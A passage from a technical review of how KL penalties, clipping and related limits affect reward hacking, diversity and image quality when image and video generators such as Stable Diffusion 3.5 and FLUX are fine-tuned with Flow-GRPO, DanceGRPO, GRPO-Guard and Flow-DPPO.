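Zhang and Liu tested the released checkpoints and also found a tie on GenEval under the benchmark's official rule. The checkpoints trained with and without the penalty both scored 0.94, and the base model scored 0.64. The official rule allows surplus objects on most prompts. Under a stricter rule that requires exactly the requested number, the scores were 0.91 with the penalty and 0.92 without. Zhang and Liu did not repeat Liu and colleagues' training runs, so their results check only the measurement.

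The two checkpoints succeed on different prompts, which the average does not show. Compared with the base model, success rates fell by more than a tenth on ten prompts without the KL term and on one prompt with it. For example, the base model draws "a white sandwich" correctly in 28% of attempts, the model trained with the KL term in 84%, and the model trained without it in 3%.

The KL-free model did better on some prompts. On "a purple bear", it passed on all 32 seeds and the penalised model failed on all 32. The base model and the penalised model both draw a purple toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear", while the KL-free model draws an animal. The KL term seems to have pulled the penalised model back towards a mistake of the base model, if a toy bear counts as a mistake. When Zhang and Liu re-scored the images and accepted teddy bears, all the sampled ones passed. The KL-free model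 had arguably learned to match the detector's labels. For "a brown orange", it drew a brown dried slice, while the other models draw the fruit in orange.

Zhang and Liu think the KL term preserved these failures by penalising changes in how the model interprets a word, and that the model could otherwise have fixed them. Of the 47 prompts that the base model never solved in 32 attempts, the KL-free checkpoint solved 45 at least once, at an average rate of 0.80. The penalised checkpoint solved 43, at an average rate of 0.72. The penalty therefore reduces performance even on the trained reward, mostly on colours, but too little to change the headline score.

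### What PickScore hides

PickScore judges the whole picture, so a smeared texture or a garish colour should lower the reward. This prevents the failure seen in the GenEval run. Liu and colleagues also attribute the good numbers partly to the overlap between PickScore and the scores they used as checks. The PickScore column is not a check for these two runs, because it reports the reward they were trained on, measured on new prompts.

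Liu and colleagues did find that the images stayed varied only with the KL term. Without it, they converged on a single style, and different seeds gave almost identical results for the same prompt. This collapse is expected from the idealised optimum at β = 0, and none of the scores in the table could detect it.

Liu and colleagues support the claim of collapse only with example images and do not measure diversity for any run. They report that training without the KL term harms quality on GenEval and text rendering, and diversity on PickScore. But Zhang and Liu show near-identical compositions from the KL-free GenEval checkpoint, which suggests that GenEval training harms diversity as well as quality.

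They also found that the penalty does not fully preserve diversity. They compared eight images per prompt by the average distance between the images' features in DINOv2, a general-purpose image-recognition network. Flow-GRPO training on GenEval with the KL term reduced that distance from 0.36 to 0.24, and on position prompts from 0.39 to 0.22. Part of the fall is harmless, since wrong images differ from one another in more ways than right ones do. Even so, losing a third of the distance is hard to reconcile with the Flow-GRPO abstract's claim of no appreciable loss of diversity. It does fit the earlier arithmetic, in which β = 0.04 penalizes near-duplicates heavily and a moderate narrowing only lightly. A comparable figure for the two PickScore runs would be more useful, but neither paper reports one.

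### Slower training, and the claim about early stopping

Liu and colleagues conclude from their learning curves that the KL penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping", which here means ending a KL-free run sooner. The two are equivalent in the idealised reweighting model. In the experiments, they describe the penalised runs as slower early on but able to match the KL-free reward after longer training, with image quality intact.

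The slowdown probably comes from both extra compute per round and a need for more rounds. Liu and colleagues refer readers to the same curves for the GPU-hours used, and the extra passes through the base model add about a quarter to the compute for each round with nine trained steps, by the earlier rough count. The penalty should not increase the number of rounds needed at the very start, because the model has not yet drifted and the pull is zero.

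The number of extra rounds a penalised run needs seems to depend on the set-up. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) made the same comparison on FUDOKI, a model that builds images from discrete tokens, using the GenEval reward and a β of 0 or 0.01. The two curves were similar, and both reached 0.93 after 3,300 training steps. Counting steps leaves out the extra pass that the penalty requires. The β of 0.01 also isn't directly comparable with Flow-GRPO's 0.04, because it weights a divergence between token choices rather than between Gaussians. Still, the penalty need not add many rounds. Flow-GRPO's speed figures for ten-step sampling can't show the penalty's effect, because Liu and colleagues measured them without the KL term.

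The claim about early stopping requires more evidence. Early stopping can replace the penalty if a KL-free run, when it first reaches a given reward, makes images as good as those of a penalised run at that reward. Liu and colleagues report numerical gold scores for one checkpoint per run. On GenEval, both checkpoints have a reward of 0.95, but DeQA is 2.77 for the KL-free one and 4.01 for the penalised one.

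If the KL-free run had only just reached 0.95, the claim holds by a wide margin. But if it had stayed near 0.95 for hundreds of rounds, much of the damage might have come after anyone watching the reward would have stopped training. The rare-failure arithmetic above shows how that could happen. A curve of the trained reward can't distinguish the two cases, because it would stay flat while the images got worse. Scoring the run's saved checkpoints on DrawBench would show when the damage occurred.

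A second set of KL-free runs suggests that the reward reached doesn't determine the amount of damage. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which proposes a different form of clipping, trained Flow-GRPO as a baseline on the same base model and rewards. It applied no KL loss to its own method and apparently none to the baseline. The table shows how two gold scores changed from each paper's own base-model figures.

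| Trained reward | ImageReward, Liu and colleagues | ImageReward, GRPO-Guard | UnifiedReward, Liu and colleagues | UnifiedReward, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| Text rendering | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| PickScore | +0.37 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.15 |

The changes have the same sign in every row, which is a useful check on the KL-free half of Flow-GRPO's experiment, but their sizes differ. *GRPO-Guard*'s GenEval run reached 0.94 after 1,860 steps and lost half as much ImageReward as Liu and colleagues' run at 0.95. The base model's ImageReward also differs between the papers (1.06 against 0.87), so their evaluation methods evidently differed somewhat. That difference and the length of training may each explain some of the gap. Either way, one KL-free checkpoint is a poor guide to how an earlier one would have scored.

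Experiments with other models give mixed results. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 on four rewards at once, with the newer GenEval2 benchmark as the main one. A β of 0.001 reduced reward hacking on the secondary rewards early in training. The run also finished with a higher GenEval2 score than the one without the penalty, and no individual reward ended up worse. This supports Liu and colleagues, because stopping early can't avoid much of the hacking if it starts early. In *UniGRPO* (2026), the images became oversaturated when training had no regularisation, and the reward on validation prompts rose and then fell, which is the pattern early stopping is meant to catch.

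Timing aside, I think the most informative result in the table is the penalised GenEval run by itself. A model can score 0.95 while staying close to the base model, by the measure the KL term uses. A high score therefore doesn't require moving as far from the base model as the KL-free run did, and the trade-off between reward and closeness is much weaker than one might have feared. This holds whether or not early stopping would have worked as well.

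### How far others have repeated it

The natural next check would be to repeat the runs with and without the KL term, on the same model with the same rewards. The papers that use Flow-GRPO as a baseline mostly do less. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) compares its method with penalised Flow-GRPO scores, which match the original table to the last digit in four of the five quality columns and so look copied. Only the UnifiedReward score differs, at 3.18 instead of the original 3.51 for GenEval. The paper's own method reached 0.97 on GenEval without the KL term, with better average quality than Flow-GRPO, so a change to the method can make up for some of what the penalty does.

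*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* reran Flow-GRPO and got 0.967 on GenEval with a DeQA of 3.86. That DeQA lies between the original's two values, much nearer the one with the penalty. On text rendering, the rerun got 0.958 with a DeQA of 3.46, below both of the original's values. The paper lists step counts, group size and image resolution as the settings it matched, but not the KL weight β, so it is hard to tell whether these runs used the penalty.

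*dFlowGRPO* compared training with and without the KL penalty, though on a different kind of model, FUDOKI. The penalty clearly improved most of the DrawBench scores without lowering the GenEval score. Even without the penalty, the trained model beat its base model on five DrawBench scores and fell slightly behind only on the aesthetic score, whereas in Flow-GRPO, training without the penalty made the images worse than before. FUDOKI may have had more room to improve, because it started from weaker images and trained without classifier-free guidance, a standard way of strengthening the prompt's influence.

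Other results suggest that a KL term doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *UniGRPO*, the usual penalty on the latents lowered the training reward considerably, but grid-like artefacts still appeared by step 250, and the researchers stopped the run. Penalising the squared difference in velocity directly worked better. The KL term differs from this only in its time-dependent weight, so that weight may have caused the problem. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) also reports that the coefficient was hard to set, because too large a β held back the reward and too small a β didn't prevent hacking. Both papers argue for an alternative, so their researchers had little reason to tune the standard term as carefully as Liu and colleagues did.

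Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) report in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that their Flow-GRPO baseline diverged after about 500 steps on a mix of text rendering and PickScore, and every time they trained it on UnifiedReward with the standard sampler. Their stated objective includes the KL term, but they didn't vary its weight β, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the divergence. They also cite the original Flow-GRPO paper's GenEval score of 0.72 after 400 GPU-hours, which gives some idea of how long it takes to reach 0.95.

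Liu and colleagues write that reward hacking still occurs on certain prompts even with the penalty, and they leave better ways of preventing it to future work. No human raters compared images from runs with and without the penalty, so how often a person would notice the difference is unknown. People would probably notice it easily in the KL-free GenEval images, which have a DeQA score of 2.77. The KL-free PickScore images for a given prompt all look alike, so raters would need to see several of them side by side to notice the problem.

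## DanceGRPO's reasons for leaving the term out

Xue and colleagues discuss the KL term in two sentences. They write that GRPO usually includes it to stop a model from over-optimising the reward, but that they omit it by default because they saw "minimal performance differences" without it.

DanceGRPO reports no numbers comparing training with and without the KL penalty. Its experiments vary which sampling steps to train, how much noise to add and how many candidate images to select from, and compare GRPO with three other training methods. No run in the paper or its appendices includes the penalty, and the list of settings has no β. Readers therefore can't tell which base model and reward were used when the penalty was tried, how strong it was or how long the run lasted.

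Either a weak penalty or a short run could explain a small difference. A penalty can have almost no effect if, for instance, the code averages it over the latent but sums the log-probabilities. Xue and colleagues show FLUX images from iterations 0 to 300, or 1,200 gradient updates at four per iteration. The penalty's pull towards the base model grows as the trained model drifts away, so the pull may still have been small by then.

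### What restrains training instead

NVIDIA's page on the reward-training method DDRL describes the regularisation in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as either a KL penalty or heuristics. DanceGRPO's heuristics include sharing the starting noise within each group. DanceGRPO reports that separate starting noise always led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation. As evidence, it shows example outputs from the video generator HunyuanVideo for one prompt, a splash of water in a glass.

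An invented example shows why sharing the starting noise within a group could help. Suppose videos from one starting noise tend to score 0.35 and videos from another tend to score 0.30. In a group drawn equally from both, the mean is about 0.325, so a video from the better noise that scores 0.34 gets a positive advantage, even though its sampling steps did worse than usual for that noise. If every video in the group starts from the better noise, the mean is about 0.35 and the same video correctly gets a negative advantage.

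Sharing the noise makes the updates less random but hardly changes the direction of training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, subtracting an average that depends only on the starting point leaves the expected update the same, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its clipping make this only approximately true. The greater randomness without shared noise fits the instability Xue and colleagues saw. It explains the reward hacking less well, though noisier updates may do more accidental damage. Shared noise does not pull the model back towards the base model.

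DanceGRPO's other main restraint is to train on several rewards at once. For each reward $k$, it computes a group-relative advantage, and then it adds them up:

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_i^k-\mu^k}{\sigma^k}$$

Here $\mu^k$ and $\sigma^k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. Adding the raw scores would give more influence to whichever reward varied more. For images, DanceGRPO combines HPS with CLIP score, which uses a network trained on captioned images to measure how well a picture matches its prompt. An image that gains 1.2 on HPS for its glossy look and loses 1.0 on CLIP score for missing the prompt has an advantage of only 0.2.

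Xue and colleagues call this "CLIP score regularization" and describe it as crucial. The KL term penalises any change in the velocity, good or bad, while CLIP score penalises only changes that make the image match the prompt less well. If every image for a prompt came out nearly the same and matched it well, neither reward would penalise the lack of variety.

The KL penalty may still help when rewards are combined, as it did in the four-reward *Flow-DPPO* runs. *Flow-DPPO* limits its updates differently from DanceGRPO, so this evidence is indirect.

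To save computation, DanceGRPO also trains on a random 60% of the sampling steps in each round, or 15 of the 25 steps for FLUX. In its tests on HunyuanVideo, set to produce single images, the first 30% of steps contributed most to the reward, but training on those alone did worse than training on all of them. Skipping steps may slow the drift a little, but because the steps are chosen at random, every step eventually gets trained and the drift can continue.

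Xue and colleagues credit GRPO itself with much of the training stability. When they used DDPO's objective with the same kind of sampler for flow-matching models, training diverged every time. DDPO normalises rewards across all prompts, whereas GRPO normalises them within each prompt's group. Neither objective has a KL penalty, so flow-matching models can train stably without one, although stable training can still produce worse images.

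### Signs of damage in DanceGRPO's own results

DanceGRPO reports scores for two image generators before training, after training on HPS alone, and after training on HPS and CLIP score together. One of them, Stable Diffusion v1.4, is an older diffusion model. The paper's PickScore figures are on a different scale from Flow-GRPO's.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
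| FLUX, before training | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX, HPS alone | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, HPS and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |
| Stable Diffusion, before training | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion, HPS alone | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion, HPS and CLIP score | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |

FLUX trained on HPS alone gains 0.068 on the reward and loses 0.098 on GenEval, about 15% of its starting score. Its images also match their prompts less well by CLIP score, and Xue and colleagues describe them as unnatural and "oily". PickScore, another preference score, still rises slightly, so checking only that score would not have revealed the problem.

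When CLIP score is added as a reward, GenEval ends at 0.687, above its starting value, and the model keeps a little over half of its HPS gain. The rise in CLIP score is weak evidence because the model is now trained to increase it. GenEval is better evidence, but it also measures whether the image matches the prompt, so it probably overlaps somewhat with CLIP score.

Stable Diffusion gains almost twice as much HPS as FLUX, yet its GenEval score rises by 0.100, with or without CLIP score in the reward. It may have had more room to improve, since its score starts at 0.421. The set-ups also differ. Xue and colleagues sample Stable Diffusion in 50 steps and FLUX in 25, and recommend classifier-free guidance for Stable Diffusion but not for FLUX.

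The video results show a smaller decline. Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on two scores from the reward model VideoAlign. Visual quality rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85. They left out VideoAlign's third score, for how well a video matches its text, because it was unstable. That score fell from 1.75 to 1.59.

Training also seems to have reduced variety. DanceGRPO shows images for one prompt, a boy cycling on a country road, before and after training, and notes in the caption that different seeds tend to give similar images afterwards. The project page repeats this observation, but Xue and colleagues don't measure diversity.

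*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains FLUX with DanceGRPO on HPS and compares it with a version that adds a learned correction. Plain DanceGRPO had the highest HPS but did worse on the more general metrics. On IDS, a diversity score where lower means more varied, the corrected version got 0.278, which was 20.1% below plain DanceGRPO. Plain DanceGRPO therefore scored about 0.35, compared with 0.280 for FLUX before training. On ASC, where higher is better, the corrected version was 57.7% above plain DanceGRPO, which implies that plain DanceGRPO lost more than a quarter of FLUX's original score. The paper promotes the correction, so its researchers had a reason to look for prompts where DanceGRPO does badly, but the result agrees with what Xue and colleagues saw by eye.

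Xue and colleagues had human artists compare outputs from before and after training, using 240 prompts for FLUX and 200 each for HunyuanVideo and the image-to-video generator SkyReels-I2V. The artists consistently preferred the trained models' outputs. If they saw only one output per model for each prompt, they couldn't have noticed that the outputs had become alike.

### Why the damage can't be blamed on the missing penalty

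All of these runs have β = 0, so they show that FLUX's GenEval score fell under KL-free training on HPS, but not whether it would have fallen with the penalty. HPS may reward a glossy look that reduces accuracy on counts and positions, and a penalised model might have learned the same look more slowly. The KL term doesn't prevent every kind of damage, as the artefacts in *UniGRPO* showed.

A KL penalty might have helped, because it would have pulled FLUX towards a base model that scored 0.659 on GenEval, and in Flow-GRPO it preserved most of the scores that were not used as rewards. But the Flow-GRPO result comes from a different model trained on different rewards, so it may not hold for DanceGRPO.

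Xue and colleagues' two FLUX runs differ, as far as the paper describes them, only in whether the reward includes CLIP score, and their GenEval scores differ by 0.126. The paper reports one result per setting, so some of that gap could be chance, though probably not most of it. KL-free training therefore doesn't have to lower GenEval on FLUX. Adding CLIP score to the reward was enough to raise it, though with a somewhat lower HPS.

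A clean test would train FLUX on HPS alone with several values of the KL coefficient β, then on HPS and CLIP score together. The HPS-only runs would show how much of the drop in GenEval score the penalty prevents. The combined runs would show whether the penalty still helps when the reward includes CLIP score.

### Whether the two papers disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO over the KL penalty disappears once the rewards are matched. Flow-GRPO found large gaps in image quality between runs with and without the penalty on GenEval and text rendering. DanceGRPO trained on neither, using scores for preference, prompt match and video quality instead. Flow-GRPO's closest equivalent is PickScore, where the runs with and without the penalty scored about equally well, so "minimal performance differences" would be a fair description of that result.

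The phrase would also fit Flow-GRPO's other two rewards if "performance" means the trained score, since runs with and without the KL term tied or nearly tied, as did the *dFlowGRPO* runs on GenEval. But the trained score can't show the over-optimisation that the KL term is meant to prevent.

Xue and colleagues came closest to a GenEval-like reward in an experiment with thresholds. An image earned 1 if its HPS was above 0.28 and 0 otherwise, and they did the same for CLIP score with a threshold of 0.39. This kind of reward treats all passing images alike, much as GenEval ignores everything except the objects it checks. They report that the model learned to pass more often, but not how the images did on other scores, which is where any damage like that in Flow-GRPO would have appeared.

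A comparison in *GARDO* (2025) contradicts "minimal performance differences". Its KL-free GRPO baseline reached a high proxy reward but did badly on diversity and on quality scores it wasn't trained on. Adding a KL penalty reduced the reward hacking but left the proxy reward more than 10 points lower for the same compute. So whether the penalty visibly changes the reward depends on the set-up, and probably on when training stops.

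The samplers also differ, as DanceGRPO uses a noise level of 0.3 at every step, whereas Flow-GRPO's noise grows towards $t=1$. The closed form for the KL term therefore gives quite different weights to the same squared velocity difference in the two methods. The table again assumes ten even steps.

| Time at start of step | Weight with Flow-GRPO's noise | Weight with DanceGRPO's noise |
|---|---|---|
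| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.10 |

With DanceGRPO's noise, the KL penalty's weight on velocity differences only doubles between the early and late steps, whereas in Flow-GRPO it grows 81-fold. At the same β, the penalty on an early velocity difference would be about thirty times as large as in Flow-GRPO. The term would therefore have restricted changes to layout much more strongly, and most of the variety between images seems to come from layout. Even a careful test of the penalty in one set-up would provide little evidence of how it behaves in the other.

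Without the KL penalty, both groups saw different seeds converge on similar images after training on a preference score. Xue and colleagues show no images from a penalised run, though, so their paper doesn't show whether the penalty would have kept FLUX's images varied, as Liu and colleagues found it did for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

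## Runs without the term that limit each update instead

With β = 0, clipping is the only part of the GRPO objective that limits how far the network moves. It measures distance from the rollout policy, which changes every round, so small changes can still add up over many rounds. *GRPO-Guard* (CVPR 2026) and *Flow-DPPO* both argue that clipping doesn't properly limit even a single update, and each proposes a different limit. Both also track gold scores during training, which shows roughly when the damage starts.

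### Why clipping rarely catches a good image

The sampler lands at the rollout policy's centre plus noise, so $x_{t-h}=\mu_{\text{old}}+\sigma_t\sqrt h\,\epsilon$. Let $d=\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the distance that this round's updates have moved the centre. Putting both into the formula for the probability ratio gives

$$\log r=\frac{d\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt h}-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}$$

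The first term is positive if the centre moved towards the point where this image landed. The second is negative whichever way the centre moved, and its size is the KL divergence between the old step and the new one. The ratio therefore depends on both whether the centre moved towards this image and how far it moved.

*GRPO-Guard* describes the result as a ratio whose mean is below 1. This holds for the ratio in Flow-GRPO's code, which is computed from the averaged log-probability. The true ratio averages exactly 1 over the rollout policy's samples, because a few huge ratios offset many small ones.

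Flow-GRPO's clipping range of $10^{-4}$, converted as before, corresponds to a limit of about ±6.6 on the full log-ratio. If an image's noise is unrelated to the update, its log-ratio is Gaussian, with a mean of minus the KL divergence and a variance of twice the divergence, so it is more likely to cross the lower limit than the upper one.

| KL divergence from the rollout policy | Images above the upper limit | Images below the lower limit |
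|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.001% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 7% |
| 6.6 | 0.015% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 98% |

Among images the network has not yet trained on in the same round, no more than about one in 7,000 passes the upper limit, however far the network moves. Images it has already trained on in that round can pass the limit more easily, because the update moved towards the good ones. Even so, *GRPO-Guard* counted the clipped samples in a Flow-GRPO run and found none past the upper limit at any step. Many were past the lower limit, but only at the last trained step.

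In the giraffe example, the loss would stop pushing the network away from image D, which has one giraffe, once D's ratio fell below the lower limit. It would keep pushing the network towards image A at full strength, because A's ratio would almost never reach the upper limit.

The bias is worst at low-noise steps, where the same change in velocity produces a much larger KL divergence. A single clipping range therefore clips many samples near the end of sampling and hardly any near the start. *GRPO-Guard* concludes that clipping fails to limit over-optimisation at the early steps.

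### RatioNorm and gradient reweighting

The first fix, RatioNorm, adds the divergence back to the log-ratio and multiplies the result by the width of the noise:

$$\log\hat r=\sigma_t\sqrt h\left(\log r+\frac{\|d\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\right)=d\cdot\epsilon$$

Adding the divergence centres the log-ratio on zero, so good and bad images are equally likely to reach their limits. Multiplying by the width removes the noise level from the formula. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and evenly spaced steps, the same change in velocity then gives the same spread in the log-ratio at every step. With this adjustment and a clipping range of $2\times10^{-6}$, the shares above the upper limit and below the lower limit were roughly equal throughout sampling.

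Rescaling the ratio also changes how strongly each step trains the network. In the Flow-GRPO baseline, the gradient's size varied about 20-fold across steps and was largest where the noise was low. After RatioNorm, the gradient is proportional to the step's length. The second fix divides the loss by that length, and the variation falls to about 2.5-fold. This division changes the steps' relative weights only when the sampler uses steps of different lengths.

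*GRPO-Guard* tested the components one at a time on text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding back the KL penalty considerably reduced the fall in the gold score. Rescaling by the noise width reduced it further but slightly slowed the rise in the proxy reward. The experiment also tested a weighting from an earlier method, TempFlow-GRPO, which multiplies each step's loss by the noise width but leaves the clipping unchanged. With this weighting, the proxy reward rose much faster and the gold score collapsed much earlier.

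### Gold scores while the proxy rises

GRPO-Guard's main experiments compare it with ordinary clipping on two generators, with Flow-GRPO as the baseline for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DanceGRPO for FLUX. The gold average in the table combines HPSv2 (a version of the Human Preference Score), ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the base model's score, so the base model averages 1.

| Model and trained reward | Training steps | Proxy, ordinary clipping | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold average, ordinary clipping | Gold average, GRPO-Guard |
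|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text | 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard has the higher gold average in every row, at nearly the same proxy reward. It prevents all of the damage on FLUX and nearly all of it on text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5. On GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the longest run, it prevents only about a third of the damage and ends 11% below the base model.

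Skills outside the trained reward show a similar gap. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on text with ordinary clipping lowered its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52, whereas GRPO-Guard's text run ended at 0.65.

The baselines used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, while GRPO-Guard used $1\times10^{-4}$ on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and $2\times10^{-4}$ on FLUX. The paper justifies the lower rates because the gradients differ in size, which is reasonable, but a lower rate might protect the gold scores by itself. Running the baselines at GRPO-Guard's rates would have shown how much of the gain came from the clipping.

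The training curves bear on the early-stopping question that Flow-GRPO left open. In the baselines, the gold score fell sharply while the proxy reward was still climbing. On text rendering, the lettering began to take up more and more of each picture around the middle of training, until the model produced correct text and little else. Stopping early enough to avoid this decline would therefore also mean a lower reward.

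A model can also collapse while its average gold score rises. The PickScore run without the KL penalty scored 16% above the base model, but it drew nearly identical faces from different seeds, some on distorted bodies. GRPO-Guard's example images have more varied faces, but the paper doesn't measure diversity. Human raters compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images for quality and overall.

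### A baseline without its own safeguard

The Flow-GRPO baseline in *GRPO-Guard* almost certainly left out the KL term, because a further test in the supplement lists "Flow-GRPO" and "Flow-GRPO + KL" as separate settings. The main results therefore show that repaired clipping beats ordinary clipping when neither is used with a KL penalty, but not whether it beats Flow-GRPO as Liu and colleagues ran it.

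The table roughly compares Liu and colleagues' penalised runs with GRPO-Guard's KL-free runs, using each paper's gains over its own base-model scores. All the runs use Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Trained reward | ImageReward, clipping with KL term | ImageReward, GRPO-Guard | UnifiedReward, clipping with KL term | UnifiedReward, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | +0.16 | −0.19 | +0.18 | −0.09 |
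| Text rendering | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| PickScore | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.33 | +0.23 |

The two papers' evaluations differ, so small gaps between their results mean little, but the GenEval gap is harder to dismiss. GRPO-Guard had less damage to prevent than Liu and colleagues' penalty did, yet its images still ended up worse than the base model's. With the GenEval reward, the penalty seems to have preserved image quality better than the repaired clipping did.

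### Flow-DPPO's mask

*Flow-DPPO* agrees that the ratio is biased but regards RatioNorm as treating a symptom. Each ratio depends on a single random draw, so two images can get opposite clipping decisions from the same network just because their noise differed. At a KL divergence of 0.5, the log-ratio has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The divergence does not depend on the random draw, and it takes no extra compute because training already calculates both centres.

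Flow-DPPO therefore removes the clipping and drops an image's contribution at a given step only if two things hold:

- The step's divergence from the rollout policy exceeds a threshold.
- The update would push the network further away. That is the case if a good image's ratio is already above 1, or a bad image's is already below 1.

Updates that pull the network back are allowed, however large the divergence. In one test, blocking every update beyond the threshold made training collapse, because no update could then bring the network back.

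The second condition is an approximation. For a good image, it checks whether the log-ratio exceeds zero, while the exact first-order test is whether the log-ratio exceeds the divergence. The two agree when the divergence is small. *Flow-DPPO* derives the exact test but doesn't evaluate it experimentally.

The main runs use a strict threshold of $10^{-7}$ with Flow-GRPO's sampler. According to the documentation for *Flow-DPPO* in the training library verl-omni, the code averages the divergence over the latent. For a latent of 65,536 numbers, the threshold then corresponds to a total divergence of about 0.0066, a thousandth of the level at which ordinary clipping clips half of the images at its lower bound. The library's example for Qwen-Image uses a threshold a hundred times looser.

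The paper also proves a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance (another measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new policies at any step, and $\xi$ the largest possible reward. For ten sampling steps, the gain is at least a first-order estimate minus $180\,\xi D^2$. Even at the strict threshold, the subtracted term is more than a third of $\xi$, so the guarantee is loose. It also covers only the proxy reward used in training, so it doesn't protect against reward hacking.

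### What the mask did for gold scores

The main single-reward experiments train on GenEval2 and score images generated from a separate set of PickScore prompts. The last column shows the average divergence from the base model at the end of training, in thousandths. The paper doesn't report this value for FLUX.1.

| Model | Method | GenEval2 | PickScore (gold) | HPSv2 (gold) | Divergence from base |
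|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Before training | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 | 0 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 | 2.34 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 | 2.05 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 | 1.16 |
| FLUX.2 (9B) | Before training | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 1.07 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.17 |
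| FLUX.1 | Before training | 23.3 | 21.91 | 0.304 | 0 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 87.8 | 21.85 | 0.311 | – |
| | GRPO-Guard | 87.6 | 21.03 | 0.276 | – |
| | Flow-DPPO | 90.7 | 21.60 | 0.300 | – |

Flow-DPPO has the best gold scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2. On FLUX.1, both of its gold scores are slightly worse than plain Flow-GRPO's, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that Flow-DPPO forgets less. On FLUX.2 with the sampler from *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling*, Flow-DPPO reached 92.6 on GenEval2, but its gold scores were lower than with Flow-GRPO's sampler.

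On both models with divergence figures, the run that ended closest to the base model had the highest gold scores, and the run that ended furthest away had the lowest. This fits the idea behind the KL term, that the total distance from the base model matters, but there are only three runs per model, and they differ in more than distance.

GRPO-Guard's poor result on FLUX.2 may be partly due to the settings Flow-DPPO used. The learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$, higher than in GRPO-Guard's own experiments, and the clipping range was the looser one that GRPO-Guard had used only for PickScore. Flow-DPPO also trained on three steps drawn from the first half of sampling, so it never trained the low-noise steps, where RatioNorm corrects the largest bias.

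Flow-DPPO's advantage was clearer when the network trained twice on each batch of images. The baselines with ordinary clipping then levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving. This makes sense because the choice of limit matters more when a round has more gradient steps. The first step of each round starts from the rollout policy, where the divergence is zero, so neither clipping nor the mask has any effect.

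The main runs in *Flow-DPPO* may have used a KL penalty. The paper's objective includes the penalty towards the base model, but the settings for the main runs give no β. The paper's one experiment on β compares the penalised runs with an "unregularized baseline", which suggests that the main runs did not use the penalty.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

JKO-GRPO, the robot-control method from Kwon and colleagues, changes the update more radically. For each action in a group, it computes a target, which is a weighted average of the group's actions that favors those that scored well and lie nearby. It then trains the network to produce that target from the same starting noise, alongside the usual clipped loss with β = 0. On a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, it succeeded in 90.3% of attempts after 400 rounds, against 84.7% for KL-free Flow-GRPO. Without clipping, JKO-GRPO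 did better than the clipped version after 80 rounds (81.7% against 77.2%) but worse after 200 (84.5% against 89.6%). On 13 scenes absent from training, average success was 38.5% before reinforcement learning, 61.9% with Flow-GRPO and 70.4% with JKO-GRPO. KL-free training did no visible harm here, but the reward was task success itself, which leaves much less room for hacking than an image score does. Each robot result also comes from a single training run.

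### Delay or replacement

If limits on each update only delayed the damage, a limited run would pass through the same pairs of proxy and gold scores as an unlimited one, just later. GRPO-Guard's higher gold averages at matched proxy rewards suggest that its limit does more than delay the damage. But most of those proxies were close to their ceiling, where a run's score can stay the same while its images keep getting worse. Flow-DPPO's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are better evidence because it beat Flow-GRPO by 22 points on GenEval2 and also had higher gold scores, so at least in that case the limit gave more reward with less damage.

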